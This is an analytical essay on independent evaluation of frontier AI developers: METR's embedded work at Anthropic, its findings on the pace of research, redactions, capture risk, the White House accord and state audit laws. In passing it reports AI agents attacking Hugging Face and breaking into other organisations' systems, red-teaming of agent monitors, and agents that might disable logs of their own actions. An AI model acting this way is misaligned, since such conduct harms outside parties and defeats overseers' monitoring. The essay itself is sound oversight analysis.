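The arrangement began with an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down AI development. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar aims could do catastrophic damage. He added that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

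Because a promise to slow down means little if nobody can check it, Amodei made embedded evaluators the first of three steps, ahead of agreements between companies in democratic countries and then between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Amodei also conceded a weakness in the company's reports about its models, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

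The precedent he gave was banking, where regulators sometimes station supervisors among a bank's employees.

### What METR received

Anthropic announced the details on 15 October. The six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal tools on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei had promised access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams.

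*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR may publish its conclusions and that Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions. Amodei's essay limited these to security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, and ruled out redacting a finding just because it was unfavourable. METR's main November report describes a broader right to redact any non-public information. Almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so what METR can publish depends largely on Anthropic's restraint. In return, METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

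Companies had wanted more control than this. Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, but it accepted free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure use of their models, and used most of them for data analysis. METR is funded by donations, and its *Updates* page lists commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Unlike a card-security assessor, which loses a fee if it upsets a client, METR could lose Anthropic's goodwill and still pay its staff. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

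However, METR depends on developers for access. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all stopped showing it unreleased models and internal records, it would still have plenty of money but much less to evaluate. That gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them, though a weaker one than an assessor has when its client pays it.

### Accenture and SecureBio

Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio, a nonprofit evaluator that specialises in biological threats, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

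The consulting firm Accenture has a larger role. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will attack models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, far more than a nonprofit such as METR could spend.

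Accenture's independence is more doubtful than METR's. It earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, and in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic that included training about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, Anthropic's model. If a damning evaluation drove customers away from Claude, Accenture could lose business too. Anthropic also pays Accenture for the evaluations, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat trial suggests Anthropic is right, but Accenture still has a conflict of interest.

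Accenture may still be good at finding faults that appear when businesses use a model. Its consultants have presumably seen many companies connect AI to their email and payment systems, so they would have useful ideas about how a fraudster could trick an email assistant. It would be riskier to rely on them to tell Anthropic to keep a profitable model off the market.

### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

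In its main report of 5 November, METR asks how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps build the next, a company may have less and less time to notice a dangerous ability in the model it is studying before a more capable one replaces it.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the question from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The work began a month before Amodei's essay and was nearly over when Anthropic announced the new access, so it is only a partial test of the October terms.

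Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it expected, including scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself, so it was mostly analysing the company's own evidence.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR measured how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025 and divided the later rate by the earlier one:

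| Calculation | Later rate ÷ earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

At a rate of 1.9, one year brings as much progress as 1.9 years did before. The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 might arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to standard tests less than other developers do.

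METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that the public can't see. METR said that a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have been surprising. News coverage left out much of this uncertainty. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning the range or well-specified tasks.

The interviews helped METR interpret the numbers. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but with AI's help they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait a week for the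 computers to run it, and the experiment may fail.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Suppose the old rate of progress was 1 and the new rate is 2. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, so AI alone would have raised the rate to

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

METR's central guesses therefore support the claim that Anthropic is moving twice as fast, but not the claim that AI has made it twice as fast. If the new rate were 3, the same calculation would give 2.6 for AI alone.

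### Had the July models crossed a warning threshold?

The second publication was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic published the Risk Report in August and gave METR a fuller, private version. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

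These two findings are compatible, because a company should set a warning threshold well below the point of danger. The disagreement seems to have been about whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's best estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

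By METR's calculation, one of the company's main measures put the speedup at 1.97. METR thought the phrase "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial when reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, but the wording mattered. The public version would have led readers to think that Anthropic was safely below the line when the company itself wasn't sure, and it could have done so even if every word was true. An outside evaluator who saw only that version could hardly have discovered this, and an employee who noticed it might have been unable to say so publicly.

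Outside evaluators can contribute most when the evidence doesn't clearly show whether a model has crossed a threshold. The developer can then choose the more convenient answer in good faith, and will usually have commercial reasons to find "not yet" convincing. It has less room to do this when the evidence is clear, because a wrong answer will make it look foolish later.

### Conclusions without the evidence

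Anthropic said it redacted most of METR's key evidence to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

The company's reason for the redactions is respectable. If AI research is already going too fast, publishing instructions for speeding it up would make matters worse. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and readers can't tell which motive was behind a given redaction.

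Readers can check METR's reasoning using the figures it published and see how much the estimate changes with the method. METR also provides a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But readers can't examine the redacted evidence or find out whether another evaluator would interpret it differently. The second problem is serious because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also says the redactions leave readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

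METR's right to publish its own conclusions prevents one kind of deception. Suppose an evaluator has ten equally informative pieces of evidence, six suggesting that progress has sped up and four suggesting that it hasn't. If the company redacts five of the six, readers who see only the remaining evidence will draw the wrong conclusion. An evaluator who has weighed all ten can still tell them that progress has probably sped up. However, if the evaluator misread the hidden five, nobody outside the company can notice the mistake.

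METR published two other pieces of work on Anthropic around the same time, under older terms:

| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the Risk Report's section on misaligned AI, 20 October | The internal Risk Report only | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| Assessment of the pace of research, 5 November | Internal data, interviews and the private Risk Report | Could redact non-public information; redacted most of the key evidence |
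| Test of the model Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | The model and some information from Anthropic | Could review and edit the summary |

Anthropic could have blocked the first of these reviews entirely, but it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic redacted heavily only after it had given up its veto. The old terms weren't necessarily better, because the first review was a fairly light one of a single document, which probably contained few secrets worth removing. An evaluator with better access learns more that the company wants to hide, so the published evidence can look thinner.

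### Before the release

Apollo Research makes the main argument for embedding evaluators, which is that tests just before a release come too late. A model in internal use may write code, run experiments and have access to the company's computers, so it could do serious harm before any customer has tried it. METR had already argued in January 2025 that testing before release did not adequately manage the risks.

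OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a check scheduled for the weeks before a launch would not necessarily have prevented the attack. An evaluator might also matter most for the email assistant months before launch, when engineers first let the underlying model act on the company's own systems.

METR's test of Claude Mythos 5.2 allows a rare comparison, because METR also studied an early version of the model in its assessment of the pace of research. For the test, METR (2026) used the model through Anthropic's interface for software developers and received some further information from a questionnaire and an interview. From this it judged in September that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. When METR published these observations in November, it directed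 readers to the other assessment for a broader picture based on much more internal information, so even METR seems to regard its ordinary tests as the weaker guide.

There is also evidence that outsiders working inside a company find faults its employees have missed. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and had also found problems. Customers never use these monitoring systems, so an evaluator who tested only finished products would not have examined them. These results don't show how many faults the visitors missed.

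Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims and publish the results. For example, a developer might claim that its monitor catches any agent that tries to turn off logging of its own actions. The evaluator would examine the developer's evidence, try to get an agent past the monitor and report whether the claim held up.

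This would give AI evaluators something like the written standard that card-security assessors have. The arrangement would work badly if the developer alone chose the claims, since it could leave out the ones it expected to fail. Evaluators would need the right to add their own.

### Friday drinks

A week after Anthropic's announcement, Aswad questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) whether the company's approach would create meaningful oversight. Others had objected as soon as Amodei published his essay.

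Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Friday nights and enjoy themselves, and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Critics use "capture" to mean that checkers gradually adopt the outlook of the people they are supposed to check.

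METR's record partly answers the concern about capture. In May 2026 METR (2026) publicly concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised its small sample and the wording of its questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the claim, but only because other evidence had appeared since. A captured evaluator that agreed with the conclusion would probably have kept quiet about the survey.

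However, METR wrote that review before its staff had desks at Anthropic. The November reports also contain unwelcome findings, but they came at the start of the new arrangement. If capture happens, it may take a year or more and appear in small ways, such as an evaluator accepting an explanation they would once have questioned further.

Chiodo's own advice makes the problem harder to avoid. He says giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none, because auditors mainly need access to people. An evaluator who talks to the same researchers every week will probably start to like some of them, but will also learn which records matter. METR could replace its staff at Anthropic every year or two, but each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

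Resembling an employee could also affect an evaluator's test results. The nonprofit Transluce found that models behave slightly differently depending on who appears to be asking, and tend to be more cautious with people who seem to work for AI companies.

### Supervisors stationed in banks

Much of the evidence about capture from the banking precedent supports Edwards. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York oversaw some of the largest American banks and stationed staff inside them. In 2009 its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had not done more to prevent the financial crisis. Beim interviewed supervisors and concluded that they had deferred too much to the banks, which made them slower to look for problems and less forceful in following up. One supervisor told him that capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

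Beim also found that people at the New York Fed were afraid to contradict their superiors, and that the search for consensus weakened their warnings. These problems were within the Fed itself, and moving its supervisors back to headquarters wouldn't have fixed them. Beim didn't compare stationed supervisors with visiting ones, so his review can't show how much of the deference came from working inside the banks.

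The report became widely known in 2014, when the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life told the story of Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed had stationed at Goldman Sachs and dismissed after about seven months. She said her superiors had pressed her to change her finding that the bank lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that this was why it dismissed her, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding who was right about Goldman.

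Adding evaluators doesn't by itself solve the problem of scope either. In 2012 JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office in London. The New York Times reported that about 110 government examiners were stationed at the bank at the time, but none worked in that unit's offices.

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) compared banks that received extra supervision because they were among the largest in their Federal Reserve district with similar banks that were not among the largest in theirs. The more closely supervised banks made less risky loans, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less. The study measured how much attention supervisors gave banks, not where the supervisors were based, but it suggests that they achieve something despite their deference.

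Unlike METR, bank supervisors work for public bodies with legal powers, so they can order a bank to change what it does, and the bank can't send them home. But most of what they find is confidential by law, so the public may not learn for years that they have become too lenient. METR has to publish conclusions under its own name, and other experts can criticise them. The bank precedent therefore supports stationing outsiders inside AI companies fairly well, but gives little support to letting the companies decide whether those outsiders can stay.

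### Six people whom Anthropic can send home

Gyges objects that METR has too few people at Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke their access. Both points describe the arrangement accurately. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks do about as much work as one person does in half a year. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, and six people can't provide that for a frontier developer.

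A small team can still answer a narrow question. Half a year of one person's work was enough to compare the private and public versions of Anthropic's claim, interview some of its researchers and estimate a rate of progress. METR's November reports are about the risks of automating AI research, but someone who knows only that independent evaluators work inside Anthropic might wrongly assume they have also checked everything else, including whether Claude gives worse answers to second-language writers.

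Security is also a good reason to limit how many outsiders have access. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident, but every person with access to a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. Making evaluators work on Anthropic's own equipment probably reduces that risk, though it also lets the company see more of what they do.

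Anthropic's ability to revoke METR's access is a more serious weakness than the size of the team. If Anthropic expelled METR after a harsh report, journalists would notice and the company would lose public trust. A gradual withdrawal would be harder to see. Managers could refuse a few more requests each month, or busy researchers could stop finding time for interviews. Employees at other companies may also be less frank with evaluators since OpenAI dismissed three safety staff.

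If Anthropic gradually reduced METR's access, METR could make this visible without revealing secrets by publishing how many requests it made each quarter, how many Anthropic refused and how long the rest took. A stronger remedy would be a law requiring developers to admit evaluators. In November, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for American legislation on frontier AI. Anthropic has also signed a White House accord that commits it to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

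### Who decides what to redact

Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be a political and commercial question, whatever technical reasons are given.

Chiodo probably goes too far. If evaluators could publish anything they saw, a developer would show them much less, and the public might lose useful conclusions along with the evidence. METR learned about unreleased models and private estimates partly because Anthropic knew that rivals wouldn't read the details. Some information, such as a weakness in a model's protection against theft, should stay secret until the company fixes it.

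Edwards's point is harder to answer, because Anthropic decides whether a redaction meets its own rules. METR can reveal that a redaction exists, and could presumably complain if the company hid something just because it was embarrassing. But METR would be complaining about the company that controls its access, and it couldn't prove its case without describing what it had agreed to keep secret. METR says some of the November redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing sensitive information.

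A referee trusted by both METR and Anthropic, such as a retired judge with technical advisers, could read the disputed passages and rule on whether each one would help a thief or a competitor. Anthropic could also agree to release redacted evidence after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless the referee extended it. AI changes so quickly that many details of how a company trained its models in the summer of 2026 will be of little use to its rivals by the end of 2027.

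A second evaluator could read the full evidence, write down its own estimate before seeing METR's, and publish only that number. If METR's estimate was 2 and the second team's was 1.9, readers would have good reason to trust both, even though the evidence was still secret. If the second team's was 1.2, readers would know that the hidden evidence was open to dispute. This would be a modest version of the repeat measurements in Gujarat and would reveal almost nothing to Anthropic's competitors.

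## The White House accord and state laws on outside AI auditors

METR's staff work at Anthropic by invitation, and Anthropic can make them leave. In 2026, American politicians began to ask for firmer arrangements. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that commits each company to strengthen its in-house checks and bring in an outsider. Illinois had already gone further in July with the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers, while California and Virginia took up the question of who may carry out such audits.

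### Four layers of checks

Trump signed the two-page accord with four chief executives: Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed, as did Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general. He ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

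Each company promised four layers of controls and audits, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail. The accord set no dates. The companies agreed some on 3 December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports:

| Layer | Who does the work | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
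| Internal controls | The teams that operate the controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them breaking into other systems | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Other employees | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | An independent body | Assess whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing |
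| Board committee | Independent directors | Receive reports from everyone above and see that someone fixes the problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord therefore combines an internal team with an outside auditor. The internal team resembles Microsoft's central security group, which checked the product engineers' work before release. The outside auditor should have less to lose by reporting bad news, and both can use the board committee to reach people who rank above the managers.

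The committee may be the most useful addition, because in several earlier cases specialists found a problem and managers did nothing about it. Amazon's researchers told executives that the Prime pages misled customers, but the executives kept the pages. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff raised months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. A committee of directors who weren't responsible for a launch might have listened. But directors usually meet only a few times a year and depend on managers for most of their information. The committee will help most if the auditor can speak to it without a manager in the room, as the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asked.

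The accord is mainly about safety work. It lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among the things companies should monitor, and its concern with break-ins reflects recent events. Mascellino writes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. None of the accord's four layers mentions fairness or privacy, so a company could keep every promise in it without checking whether its email assistant works for people writing in a second language.

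### Deadlines without penalties

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", but Duball reports that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, so the accord may change less than it appears to. Anthropic, for example, could argue that its arrangements with METR and Accenture already provide the outside layer.

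The December dates make the promises easier to check. On 1 January anyone can ask the six companies which auditors they have hired, and a company with no answer will look bad. Without those dates, a company could have said for years that it was working on hiring them.

But a company could easily meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract on 31 December for a two-week review in late 2027. OpenAI's promise of computing power for its Superalignment team was much more precise, and the company reportedly broke it without penalty.

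The order of the deadlines is also odd. The companies must hire their auditors by the end of December but don't need minimum standards for their controls until the end of January, so for the first month an auditor may have little to audit against. Starting early makes some sense, because an auditor can warn a company that a control can't be tested as written. However, an auditor who helps write the standards will later be checking its own advice.

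The companies must also draft plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). They promised to monitor how their models behave in "critical areas", but Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined these areas.

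Critics objected to the whole approach. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants legal liability and regulation, and thinks the race between developers drives unsafe decisions. Auditors cannot end that race, because if five companies delay their models over auditors' concerns and a sixth releases one, the five will be under pressure to follow.

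Zuckerberg defended the accord as "a start", and according to its text, it may make sense to turn the four layers into law. The accord could be a useful first draft of such a law, provided that the companies' experience in 2027 becomes public. But Trump told reporters that the models are so complex that it is very hard for somebody to come in and inspect them. That is true for an inspector with only a checklist and an afternoon, but it is a better argument for giving outsiders more time and access than for doing without them.

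### Who counts as an independent auditor?

The accord doesn't explain who is qualified to be an outside auditor or what would make one independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, because two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. A developer would have an "independent external auditor" whether it hired a team of specialists for six months and let them publish, or asked the consultants who had designed its controls to look at one product.

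Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assessments of AI systems, so she has a commercial interest in the answer. Her remedies include accreditation and independent quality reviews, which an established firm like hers could probably satisfy more easily than a small nonprofit. But her criticism is right, because some card industry assessors missed serious flaws despite detailed rules, and the accord has no such rules.

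Desai also argues, fairly, that neither testing models nor auditing companies qualifies someone to assess everything. People who test models understand how they behave and how someone might attack them, while people who audit companies know how to examine evidence and tell whether a control operates. A team for the email assistant would need one person who can trick it into paying a fraudster and another who can establish whether managers read the report when this happened last spring.

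The accord also lets a company choose an "evaluator" instead of an auditor, although evaluators often have no fixed standard to check against. If a company announces that it satisfied the accord by using an evaluator, the public may assume the evaluator checked much more than it agreed to.

The accord leaves each company to decide who controls what becomes public, along with the other points Bogen would use to judge independence in her survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology. Auditors under the accord also check only whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company could get a clean report even if its controls are far too weak. SOC 2 reports have a similar weakness because the company describes its own controls.

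The four layers also do not require anyone to publish the auditor's report, which goes to a committee of the company's board. The signatories say the layers will give the public confidence, but customers may soon hear that an auditor has examined a model without learning what the auditor found.

Under the accord, the developers will meet regularly to work out standards together. Faisal reports that the government will communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic set up in 2023. Huang said after the signing that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Amodei was more cautious and said that how to address the risks was still under discussion.

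Developers can reasonably claim a large part in this work because they know their models best, and a standard written without them could require tests that nobody can perform. But they also have reasons to prefer a standard they can already meet. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, so on that question at least, the public shouldn't leave the drafting to developers.

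According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the government may go further and let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs the task force that oversees the accord, would decide. The card networks' council is an imperfect precedent. An industry created it and it has run for two decades, but the networks wrote rules mainly for merchants and processors, whose carelessness could cost the networks and their banks money, while AI developers would be writing rules for themselves. A better model might be the body that polices American stockbrokers, which can fine and expel its members and needs a government agency's approval for its rules.

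### Illinois, California and Virginia

Three states passed laws on outside AI auditors in 2026, and they deal with different parts of the problem:

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Virginia HB 797 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Large frontier developers | A state agency, and anyone who offers AI audits | A commission of the state legislature |
| Main duty | Hire an independent third party for a yearly audit | The agency organises the writing of standards, and auditors must register | Study how to license auditors and recommend a law |
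| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The laws regulate auditors and do not assign them | Open |
| Access and publication | The law sets rules for both | Auditors must meet standards of transparency | Open |
| Sanctions | Fines, with a separate amount for repeat violations | Unregistered firms may not offer or carry out AI audits | None, since it is a study |
| Timing | In force 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 | Signed 9 September 2026, with standards still to come | Possible bill in early 2027 |

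Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York, which already required large developers to disclose their safety practices. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), regulation is shifting more broadly from disclosure to independent verification. METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report shows why verification matters, because readers who saw only the public version would have thought the company was more confident than it was.

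A large developer in Illinois will have to write and publish a safety framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Employees must also have ways to raise concerns in confidence. This may be as valuable as the audit itself, because an auditor who visits once a year will learn much more if the staff aren't afraid to talk.

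The main weakness is that the developer both writes the framework and chooses the auditor. Suppose one developer promises to test whether every model can help with biological weapons before any employee can use it, while another promises only to "consider" such tests. The second developer can more easily get a clean report. Publishing the frameworks should help, since outsiders can compare them. But an auditor who objects to a weak framework may lose the client, and the Gujarat trial suggests that this threat can make audits nearly worthless. Illinois could adopt that trial's method of paying auditors from a pool without changing much else in the law.

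Illinois will probably avoid the main weakness of New York City's audits of hiring software, which was that employers could decide for themselves that the law didn't apply, because the Illinois law covers only a small group of large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law's definitions and thresholds closely track California's, which single out developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. State officials could probably list all the covered companies and contact any that had not produced an audit.

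The later start is harder to defend. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains that most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to hire an auditor begins in January 2028, 13 months after the companies agreed the accord's deadlines. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, those 13 months will bring about as much progress as 26 months used to. But a rushed audit in 2027 might have set a low standard that later auditors copied.

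California has concentrated on the auditors. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for "independent verification organisations", and AB 1405 creates a public register. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, reports that AB 1405 also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that no unregistered person or company may offer or conduct an AI audit. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on the Illinois bill, so its optimism about them is to be expected.

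Each approach depends on the other, because requiring developers to hire auditors does little good if anyone can claim the title, and the public won't benefit from a register of good auditors that developers never hire. A developer that works in both states could eventually have to hire an auditor under Illinois law, and could choose one from California's register.

A simple register records who is in the business and lets the state remove people who break the rules, whereas a licence requires auditors to prove their competence before they start. Virginia's commission will study licensing, which offers the public more protection but requires somebody to decide first what a competent AI auditor must know. A poorly designed exam could admit people who are merely good at exams and exclude those with the rare skills that matter most.

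The definition of an "audit" could also cause problems. METR, which is based in California, calls itself an evaluator. If the register covers only work called an audit, a weak firm could avoid registering by calling its work an evaluation. But covering every outside test of a model could burden academic research such as the Gender Shades study, which was done without a client or anyone's permission. California would do best to regulate reports that a developer pays for or cites as assurance, and leave other research alone.

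These laws may not last in their present form. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and Duball notes that Congress has tried to override state AI rules. If Congress succeeded without passing its own audit requirement, only the voluntary accord might remain. Similarly, Illinois has reserved AI regulation to the state rather than its cities, which would presumably stop Chicago from copying New York City's law.

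The European Union's AI Act sets detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, covering matters such as data quality and human oversight, but it lets the providers of many of these systems assess their own compliance. A vendor of hiring software in Europe, for example, must consider far more than the impact ratios that New York requires, but it can usually do so with its own staff, while a New York employer needs an independent auditor. Outside certifiers do examine some other products, including many medical devices that contain AI. European authorities can investigate a provider later, but at the time of sale a customer often has only the provider's own assessment to rely on.

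### Why audit the whole company?

*Frontier AI Auditing* remains the fullest proposal for outside audits. Brundage and colleagues published it in January 2026, before the accord and all three state laws. They want auditors to examine a developer's internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions, as well as its finished products.

A model that behaves well in a test can still do harm if thieves copy it or if engineers give it too much access to the company's systems. Microsoft's stolen key belonged to a service that had run for years, so a review of the newest product would have missed it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any release. An auditor also needs to know what happens after a bad result. If staff found a serious fault in March and managers released the model unchanged in April, an auditor may learn more about the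 company from the minutes of the April meeting than from another month of testing.

Auditing a whole company, though, takes longer, exposes more secrets and makes a short conclusion harder to write. A report that a company's "safety practices are sound" could mislead more people than a report on one model's ability to hack, because readers will apply it to everything the company does.

The four AI Assurance Levels are partly an answer to this. At the lowest level, an auditor has limited time and access, and still has to trust much of what the company says. Each higher level gives the auditor more access to private information and relies less on the company's word. At the highest, checks would run continuously and work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues have in mind the level of confidence that rival countries would need before relying on a treaty.

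Suppose a developer claims that none of its AI agents can switch off the log of their own actions. An auditor with limited access might read the company's test results and spend two weeks attacking a copy of the system, trusting that the copy matched the original. With more access, the auditor could choose which real logs to inspect and question the engineers who maintain them. To rule out deception, the auditor would need something like tamper-proof equipment that recorded the agents' actions without relying on the company to handle the data.

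The extra confidence could be large. In the earlier illustration, a clean report from an outsider with little access lowered a 20% risk of a serious fault to 14.5%. If an auditor found 90% of such faults and reported 90% of those, a clean report would lower it to

(0.2 × 0.19) ÷ (0.2 × 0.19 + 0.8) ≈ 4.5%

Nobody knows which level would achieve such rates, and an auditor with a high level of access might still look in the wrong places. The levels describe how well the auditor checked the company's claims, so they can't show whether the company made the right ones.

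Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the next one as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The minimum is modest, since the best current practice already meets it, but the accord doesn't require it. The six companies could improve the accord with little effort by announcing which level each audit is meant to reach when they name their auditors.

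### Certificates for AI agents

Most companies that sell AI products don't train frontier models. The maker of the email assistant probably rents its model from a developer, so neither the accord nor the Illinois law would require it to hire an auditor. Its customers might still ask for a certificate.

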